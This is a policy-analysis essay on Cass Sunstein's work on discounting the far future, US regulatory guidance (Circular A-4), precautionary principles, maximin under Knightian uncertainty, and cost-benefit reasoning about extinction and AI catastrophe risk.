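Discounting at the market rate of return assumes that the money stays invested. The economist Robert Lind objected that no institution can guarantee this over centuries, which is also the weakness of the climate fund that Sunstein and Rowell proposed. This risk can be expressed as a lower rate of return. If a fund earns 5.5 percent but has a 2 percent chance each year of being emptied, its expected return is about 3.4 percent, and it has only about a 13 percent chance of lasting a century. The risk of a catastrophe that destroys the investments would lower the expected return in the same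 way.

Kenneth Arrow, another economist, suggested looking for investments that later generations cannot plunder. Emission cuts seem to qualify because a later generation cannot spend an undamaged climate as it could spend money, though it could respond to a cooler planet by burning more coal. Weisbach and Sunstein's defenders can also point out that a legacy can take the form of scientific knowledge, schools or lower public debt instead of a fund, and that knowledge at least is hard to squander. But these assets benefit whoever inherits them, and the people most exposed to floods in Bangladesh may inherit little.

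### Poor beneficiaries and a negative rate

Revesz and Shahabian argue that none of the standard reasons for discounting supports using the financial rate of return for future generations. Market rates partly reflect how people save for their own old age, which reveals little about what they owe to others. The argument from opportunity cost fails if the damage is irreversible or prevention becomes more expensive, as Revesz had already argued against Keeler and Cretin. The argument from growth relies on treating forests and clean air like ordinary consumer goods, which implies that richer generations will care less about them.

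Weisbach and Sunstein can answer part of this without changing the rate. If delay makes prevention more expensive, cutting emissions now has a higher return and will more often beat the market. If people will pay more for forests as they get richer, analysts should count a larger benefit, just as they should use a higher value of a statistical life when incomes rise. Weisbach and Sunstein have no comparable answer for losses that no amount of money can replace, because analysts can't calculate a return on preventing them.

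In *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2017) objects to using time as a stand-in for wealth. Economists discount future benefits because later people will on average be richer. But climate damage varies greatly between people and between possible futures, and a rate based on average growth gives a poor family's loss in 2100 the same low weight as a rich family's. Tarsney concludes that a discount rate is at best a poor proxy for the moral considerations it is supposed to represent.

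Like Revesz and Shahabian, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013) point out in *Climate Policies Deserve a Negative Discount Rate* that the people who pay are often richer than the people protected. They go further and conclude that a dollar of benefit should count for more than a dollar of cost. Suppose an American with $50,000 a year pays for a policy that helps someone with $10,000 a year a century from now. Consumption falls by about 1.6 percent a year between the payer and the beneficiary. With Nordhaus's values for η and ρ, the Ramsey formula gives a rate of 2 × (−1.6) + 1.5, or about −1.7 percent, so a dollar for the future person counts for more than five dollars today. Fleurbaey and Zuber add that over very long periods the worst-off people in the worst possible future dominate the calculation, much as the lowest rate does in Weitzman's argument.

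Their conclusion follows if the payers are richer than the beneficiaries. But the same reasoning supports helping poor people now. Quiggin observes that on Stern's assumptions, an extra dollar for a Bangladeshi living on $500 is worth as much as $100 for an American living on $50,000. With Nordhaus's η of 2, it would be worth the same as $10,000 for the American. Weisbach and Sunstein could therefore accept the moral claim and still ask, as Schelling did, whether cutting emissions is the best way to help the poor.

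### Viscusi's case for one rate

Viscusi rejects special treatment for future generations. He wants governments to count effects on them in full and then discount those effects at the same riskless rate they apply to everyone else. He considers this already generous, because a government guided only by the preferences of current citizens might give future people no weight at all. He cites a European survey in which people under 35 were willing to pay 2.8 percent more for petrol to help the environment, while those aged 65 and over would pay only 1 percent more.

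He also warns that using separate rates for living and future people produces inconsistencies. At 3 percent for people now living and 1 percent for those not yet born, preventing a $1 million loss in forty years would be worth about $307,000 today if the victim is now a baby, but $672,000 if the victim will be born next year. The difference is hard to justify. A low rate can also harm the environment. The US Bureau of Reclamation used rates as low as 2.5 percent to justify dams that flooded scenic valleys and killed fish, and a higher rate would have stopped some of those dams.

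These are good arguments against a rate that depends on a person's date of birth. They don't apply to a rate that falls over time because of uncertainty, since that rate would treat the baby and the child born next year alike. And because Viscusi wants a riskless rate, his single rate may be close to the one Quiggin recommends for climate policy.

### The social cost of carbon

Sunstein soon had to apply these ideas in government. The social cost of carbon is the dollar value of the damage done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, and agencies use it to calculate the benefits of climate rules. In 2010, while he headed the White House office that reviews regulations, a group of federal agencies published four estimates of it. They were about $5 a ton at a 5 percent discount rate, $21 at 3 percent and $35 at 2.5 percent, plus $65 for the possibility of unusually severe damage. The sevenfold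 difference between $5 and $35 was due entirely to the discount rate.

The group left out 7 percent, although OMB's guidance recommended it for other rules. It included 5 percent in case climate damage rises and falls with the market, and 2.5 percent partly because future interest rates are uncertain. So Quiggin's question about risk and Weitzman's about uncertainty both influenced the official figures.

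By 2025 Sunstein was willing to name a rate. In *Climate Justice in Theory and Practice* (2025), an extract from his book, he writes that at present a rate "in the general vicinity of 2 percent makes sense." He rejects rates of 5 or 7 percent and rates near or below 1 percent. At 2 percent, Presentville's pollution fails by a wide margin. In practice, his rate puts him near the ethicists. Over a century it divides a future sum by about 7, compared with 4 for Stern's rate and more than 200 for Nordhaus's.

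He still gives a positivist's reason, saying in an interview for Cambridge Judge Business School's *Should wealthy nations help vulnerable countries?* (2025) that people born in 2040 are worth no less than people born in 1990, and that the rate should reflect only the growth of investments. He is less convincing when he remarks in the extract that we would be much worse off if our ancestors had used a zero rate. They would have chosen some poor investments, but they might also have consumed less and left us more.

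### What US agencies use now

Official guidance moved to Sunstein's figure and then away from it. In Circular A-4, Joshua Bolten (2003), then director of OMB, told agencies to report results at discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. The 3 percent rate was for rules that mainly affect consumption, and the 7 percent rate was for rules that displace private investment. The circular also allowed agencies to try a rate below 3 percent for effects on future generations, which Viscusi criticised.

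In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced the earlier Circular A-4 with a version that set a default discount rate of 2 percent. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, this rate applied to effects up to 2079, then fell gradually to 1.1 percent for the most distant effects. The revision also dropped the 7 percent rate, and the article *Circular A-4* (2025) explains that agencies were to use a "shadow price of capital" instead. If a rule displaces private investment, the agency multiplies that part of the cost by a factor reflecting the lost returns, then discounts everything at the low rate. With a factor of 1.2, for example, $10 million of displaced investment counts as $12 million. By comparison, using 7 percent instead of 2 percent would reduce the present value of a benefit a century away by a factor of about 120. The method still accounts for opportunity cost, which concerned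 Weisbach and Sunstein, but does so in the cost estimate rather than the discount rate.

President Trump's Executive Order 14192, quoted in EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, directed OMB to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version. OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, and agencies returned to discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. On April 8, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) also revoked the 2023 version of Circular A-94, which covers federal spending programmes, and reinstated the 1992 version with its 7 percent rate. The Treasury forecasts that OMB published in 2026 do not change the regulatory rates, because OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* states that they do not apply to regulatory analysis.

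### What courts should accept

Courts can strike down a rule if the agency acted arbitrarily, and an unexplained discount rate may be enough. In two cases, judges on a federal appeals court gave more weight to the agency's explanation than to the rate itself. In 1985 they rejected the Department of Energy's 10 percent rate because the department had not explained it properly. In 1994 the same court upheld a 15 percent rate that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission applied to hydroelectric licences.

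Sunstein and Rowell endorsed that approach in 2007. They thought an agency should have to explain an implausibly high or low rate, such as 8 percent or 0.2 percent, and gave 10 percent as an extreme case that a court might reject. Otherwise they wanted judges to defer to the agency, partly because lawsuits can delay useful rules. In 2009 Weisbach and Sunstein wrote that an agency that ignored the argument for declining rates under uncertainty "should be legally vulnerable on the grounds that it has acted arbitrarily."

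His later work on climate policy is more specific about the numbers. The abstract of *The Arithmetic of Climate Change* (2021), an early draft, describes a 2 percent rate as straightforward to defend in court and a 7 percent rate as exceedingly difficult. *Arbitrariness Review and Climate Change* (2023), first released in a longer version in 2022, groups 1 percent with 7 percent as hard to defend. He still wants judges to examine an agency's reasons instead of choosing between economic theories.

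Sunstein's view of 7 percent fits his arguments well. An agency that followed the reinstated guidance and discounted climate damage only at that rate would have to ignore both the return on safe investments and the effect of uncertainty. His view of 1 percent is harder to reconcile with them. He recommends a rate near the lowest expected long-run return, and inflation-protected Treasury bonds have at times yielded less than 1 percent, and even less than zero. An agency that expected such returns to persist could use his method to justify 1 percent. The 2023 circular's rate for the most distant effects was 1.1 percent.

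## How Sunstein weighs catastrophic and irreversible losses

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies a loss by its probability and discounts the result. This works well for a steady flow of accidents, but even with a settled discount rate, it works less well for losses that nobody can repair or that are large enough to cripple a society. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposed separate precautionary principles for irreversible and catastrophic losses. He has also defended, within limits, the more drastic rule of maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

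Sunstein came to these rules as a critic of the precautionary principle, under which, as many environmentalists use it, governments should act against a possible harm before scientists have proved it. He objects that regulation creates dangers too. For instance, a ban on nuclear power may lead to more coal burning, so a government that had to avoid every possible harm could neither impose the ban nor refuse it.

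### Paying for an option

The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle applies when nobody can undo a harm and regulators know little about how large or likely it is. Sunstein thinks regulators should then pay to keep the option of preventing the harm later. The idea comes from finance, where an option gives its owner the right, but not the duty, to buy or sell something at a fixed price.

Suppose a dam would earn $20 million but flood a valley. There is an even chance that biologists will discover within ten years that the valley contains something worth $30 million, and otherwise it has no special value. Building now has an expected gain of $5 million, so the dam passes a cost-benefit test. Waiting ten years would cost $2 million in lost revenue if the dam then went ahead. Half the time the government would build the dam and gain $18 million, and half the time it would leave the valley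 alone and gain nothing. The expected gain from waiting is therefore $9 million, and the option to spare the valley is worth $4 million. If the delay cost more than $10 million, building at once would be better.

This calculation uses a probability that regulators usually lack in the cases Sunstein has in mind. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, admits that the lack of information that makes waiting attractive also tends to prevent an agency from calculating the costs and benefits of delay. Regulators may know that an option is worth something without knowing how much to pay for it.

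Precautions can be irreversible as well. A government that replaces its coal plants can't recover the money if global warming turns out to be mild. The economists Lawrence Summers and Richard Zeckhauser concluded in 2008 that when people expect to learn more, greater uncertainty about climate damage may justify either more or less action today. The principle also helps little against a danger that arrives without warning, because an option is valuable only if people learn something in time to use it.

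### Catastrophes with a known probability

Sunstein defends the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle partly because people sometimes overlook very large losses that are unlikely, and because politicians put off precautions that cost money now and help someone else later. His remedy begins with expected value. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), as quoted in City Journal, he compares two risks that each amount to 100 expected deaths, and writes that a 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths deserves no less attention than a 50 percent chance of 200 deaths.

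He would then give extra weight to the scale of the disaster. A catastrophe that kills ten million people at once may also destroy the hospitals and harvests that the survivors depend on, so it can be worse than 10,000 accidents that kill 1,000 each. People also pay more for insurance than their expected losses, and a society might reasonably do the same. To apply the principle, regulators need at least a rough idea of the probability and size of the harm and the cost of the precaution.

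Sunstein rejects Dick Cheney's "1 percent doctrine", under which the government should treat a 1 percent chance of catastrophe as a certainty. In the example above, the doctrine would count 100 expected deaths as 10,000, so officials could approve a precaution certain to kill 5,000 people. City Journal gives the example of closing American borders to keep out a smuggled nuclear weapon, a measure that might cause thousands of deaths by increasing global poverty. Sunstein warns that a long war meant to prevent another September 11 could create more terrorists.

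According to the review, leaders most need guidance when they can't know the real risks, and in those cases Sunstein's advice to consider magnitude as well as probability only adds more uncertainty. Much of his later work is about this problem.

### Maximin when nobody knows the probabilities

Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is a situation in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't give their probabilities. John Maynard Keynes gave the example of the interest rate twenty years ahead. If he was right, averaging over possible discount rates requires probabilities that nobody has.

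Regulators can sometimes decide without knowing the probabilities. Sunstein imagines a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worth adopting because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. He calls this breakeven analysis, and it fails when the range includes both large gains and catastrophic losses.

Another option is to treat all outcomes as equally likely, but Sunstein considers this arbitrary, since the probabilities depend on how the outcomes are listed. If the list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", a catastrophe has a probability of one half. Splitting "no catastrophe" into mild harm and no harm reduces that probability to one third.

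Maximin doesn't use probabilities. The table compares a ban with two new technologies. The one with the small downside is Sunstein's example, and the other is the same except that its downside is a loss of $900 billion.

| Choice | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Chance of the bad outcome above which a ban has the higher expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | $0 | $0 | |
| Allow, small downside | +$2 billion | −$10 million | 99.5 percent |
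| Allow, catastrophic downside | +$2 billion | −$900 billion | 0.22 percent |

A regulator who follows maximin bans both technologies, because a ban yields zero, which is better than any loss. If the chance of the bad outcome is 1 percent, the technology with the small downside has an expected value of about $1.98 billion, which the ban forgoes. The other technology has an expected value of about −$7 billion, so banning it is right under both maximin and expected value.

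Sunstein borrows his defence of maximin from Rawls, who thought it suitable when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions and argued that climate change meets them. Sunstein disagrees about climate change, because eliminating its worst cases would require enormous immediate spending and would probably raise energy prices, unemployment and poverty. He also worries that the principle could be trivial, since everyone will agree to a precaution that costs almost nothing without needing a theory.

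He therefore relaxes the requirement that people care little for the gains. In his view, regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. This is a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities. Regulators must judge the size of the differences between outcomes, because a ranking from best to worst would treat losses of $10 million and $900 billion alike.

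Sunstein's support for maximin has varied. In *Laws of Fear*, his 2005 book on the precautionary principle, he called it "an appealing decision rule whenever uncertainty is present". In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) described it as generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", because it is likely to reduce well-being. He made three exceptions. The first is for catastrophes whose expected cost already justifies eliminating them, where maximin adds nothing to ordinary analysis. The others are for Knightian uncertainty and for "fat tails", in which extreme outcomes are unusually probable. For example, if a loss ten times as large is only five times as rare, the larger losses contribute more to the expected total. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Sunstein (2021) put more stress on the exceptions, arguing that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is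 too disastrous to contemplate.

### Objections to maximin

Economists who criticised Rawls said that only someone with infinite risk aversion would use maximin. If one option offers a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth and a tiny chance of a terrible outcome, while another guarantees something between very bad and just short of terrible, maximin requires choosing the second. Sunstein answers that the example gives probabilities, so it isn't a case of Knightian uncertainty. He accepts that the objection could succeed when people know that the probability lies within a narrow range of small values, such as 0.02 to 0.05 percent.

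Milton Friedman, following the statistician Leonard Savage, denied that Knightian uncertainty exists, because we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event. For example, a regulator who bans the technology with the $900 billion downside acts as though the chance of disaster were above 0.22 percent. Sunstein replies that one could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. Those inferences wouldn't show that the dogs know the odds, and regulators may not know them either.

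The reply works well against the claim that choices reveal knowledge, but less well against the argument that a regulator has to choose anyway and should check whether the implied probability is believable. If engineers who know the technology think 0.22 percent is absurdly high, that is a reason to allow the technology. Gardiner himself applies maximin only to "realistic" threats, and Sunstein points out that dismissing a threat as unrealistic already involves some judgment of probability.

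Sunstein also concedes that pure Knightian uncertainty is "pretty rare". More often, officials can give a probability range, such as "above 1 percent but below 5 percent". Anywhere in that range, the technology with the small downside passes a cost-benefit test and the one with the catastrophic downside fails, so officials don't need maximin to choose between them.

The more practical objection is that maximin can lead to ruinous spending. Sunstein imagines a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many lesser but still extremely bad hazards, some with a 90 percent chance of happening. If the society spends what is needed to eliminate even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the hazards that are very likely to happen. He accepts this objection, and it is the main reason he wants regulators to consider a precaution's cost before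 adopting it.

Eliminating a risk can also mean losing benefits. In *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, Rowell argues that policymakers have a large literature on catastrophes but nothing comparable on "miracles", such as a cure for cancer. Sunstein uses her point to caution against eliminating the risks of new technologies. When two options have similar worst cases but one has a far better best case, he would choose that one, following maximax, the opposite of maximin.

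### Discounting an extinction

Sunstein's rules for catastrophes do not specify how to discount future ones. Suppose, in an example created for this report, that a danger would kill eight billion people in 200 years, and a programme today would reduce its probability by 1/1,000. At $8 million per death, the loss would be $64 quadrillion, and the reduction in risk would be worth $64 trillion before discounting.

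| Discount rate | Spending justified today |
|---|---|
| None | $64 trillion |
| 2 percent | $1.2 trillion |
| 3 percent | $173 billion |
| 7 percent | $85 million |

At Sunstein's preferred discount rate of 2 percent, the programme justifies about 14,000 times as much spending as at 7 percent. An agency that reported results at 3 and 7 percent, as current federal guidance recommends, would value the programme at either $173 billion or $85 million. Rising incomes would increase all these figures. If the value of a statistical life grew by 1.1 percent a year, the estimate at 2 percent would be about $11 trillion. None of the figures includes the people who would have been born after the catastrophe.

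The calculation applies the value of a statistical life to risks far larger than the small personal ones it is based on. Nobody could pay $64 quadrillion, which is more than 500 times the world's yearly output. Even for an immediate risk of 1/1,000, the same value implies that everyone would pay $8,000, though billions of people earn less than that in a year. But wage studies don't measure what people would pay to save their children or preserve humanity. The true figure could be higher or lower.

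The opportunity cost argument is also weaker here, because Kysar's point about compensation applies to it too. An investment of $85 million at 7 percent will grow to $64 trillion in 200 years, but nobody will collect it if humanity has died out. If humanity survives, the investment will have made people richer, but it won't have made their survival more likely.

The comparison makes sense only if somebody can spend the money on prevention before the danger arrives. Waiting to spend it may be reasonable for an asteroid due in 200 years, since later engineers will probably be better at deflecting it. But later spending can't prevent a change in the climate that people can stop only in the next few decades.

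### Posner, and Summers and Zeckhauser

Richard Posner, a federal judge and a pioneer of the economic analysis of law, was more willing to put a price on extinction. In *Catastrophe* (2004), he deliberately valued it low, at $600 trillion, or roughly $100,000 for each person then alive. One of his examples was a particle accelerator on Long Island that some people feared might produce a form of matter that could destroy the Earth. If the chance of this was 1 in 10 million a year, the expected loss was $60 million a year, enough to affect a decision about whether the experiments were worthwhile. Valuing each life at $8 million would have raised the expected loss to about $5 billion a year.

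Posner also worked backwards from spending to probability. If a government will spend no more than $6 million a year to prevent a $600 trillion loss, and that money would remove the danger, it is acting as though the yearly chance of the loss were at most 1 in 100 million. Officials can then ask scientists whether they believe that number. Posner's use of implied probabilities is better than Friedman's because he treats them as something to check.

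Summers and Zeckhauser recommend lower discount rates for the far future, but they argue that even human extinction should not get infinite weight. If it did, any action that reduced its probability, however slightly, would be justified, whatever the sacrifice, and expected value analysis would become as extreme as maximin. Like Posner, they keep extinction within cost-benefit analysis. Sunstein prefers this approach too, but he is willing to use a different rule when nobody can estimate the probabilities.

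### Counting only people now alive

If a catastrophe could happen soon, the discount rate and what we owe future generations matter much less. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more than governments now do to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. Their argument doesn't rely on benefits to future generations.

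The United States has about 340 million people. Reducing each person's risk of death by 1 in 1,000 would prevent 340,000 expected deaths, worth about $2.7 trillion at $8 million each. If the deaths would otherwise occur in ten years, the present value is about $2.2 trillion at a 2 percent discount rate and $1.4 trillion at 7 percent. Even Sunstein and Rowell's Last Generation, which has no descendants, would have reason to spend heavily to reduce the risk.

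Shulman and Thornley think that voters would accept such a policy and that it would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave overwhelming weight to future people. The two policies would differ more on some projects than on others. For example, a shelter from which a few thousand survivors could rebuild civilisation might be extremely valuable to future generations, but it would save too few people now alive to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test if it were expensive.

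The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in 2025. He estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least as large. At a value of $10 million per statistical life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. In most versions of his model, it is worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the danger, even with no concern for future generations. The right amount depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which is very hard to estimate. A 1 percent risk is also much larger than the risks in most of the wage studies used to value a statistical life.

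Federal guidance briefly followed this general approach. In its 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the Biden administration told agencies to apply quantified cost-benefit analysis to catastrophic and existential risks. The Trump administration removed that instruction when it returned to the 2003 circular.

### What Sunstein says about extinction and AI

Sunstein discusses human extinction only briefly in his 2024 essay, mostly as an example of an outcome whose probability nobody knows. He notes that some people think AI creates an uncertain risk of extinction, but doesn't say whether he agrees. He asks whether the chance of "horrific harm" from AI in the next fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and sees no basis for an answer. He also doubts that most people could estimate the chance that at least 100 million human beings will be alive in 10,000 years.

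Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. But he concludes that when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, "it is reasonable to take strong protective measures". AI is one of his examples. If the result is too many precautions, he writes, "so be it." He doesn't specify the measures, and he describes his concluding paragraphs as a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

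Others have applied maximin to AI with fewer reservations. An article in Lawfare describes a widely held view that policymakers can maximise welfare by using maximin when a new technology creates a "nontrivial risk of catastrophic harm". Sunstein's method doesn't support so broad a rule, because he would also ask how much people lose by giving up the technology. Since he expects the gains from AI to be very large, a permanent ban would probably fail his test, but delaying a new system by a few months for safety testing would be much easier to justify.

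A pause of several years is harder to judge. Some people would die during the pause who might have lived with better medicine. But later generations would still get that medicine, whereas extinction would deprive them of everything. Sunstein's 2006 principle about irreversible harm therefore favours some delay, if researchers are likely to learn something useful in the meantime.

Breakeven analysis can at least show how much a regulator would have to believe a programme reduces risk to justify its cost. If Americans would each pay $80 to reduce their risk of death by 1/100,000, they would together pay about $27 billion. A safety programme that cost that much would be worthwhile if it reduced each person's risk of dying soon in an AI catastrophe by at least 1/100,000. Officials may find it easier to judge whether a programme meets that threshold than to estimate the total risk from AI.
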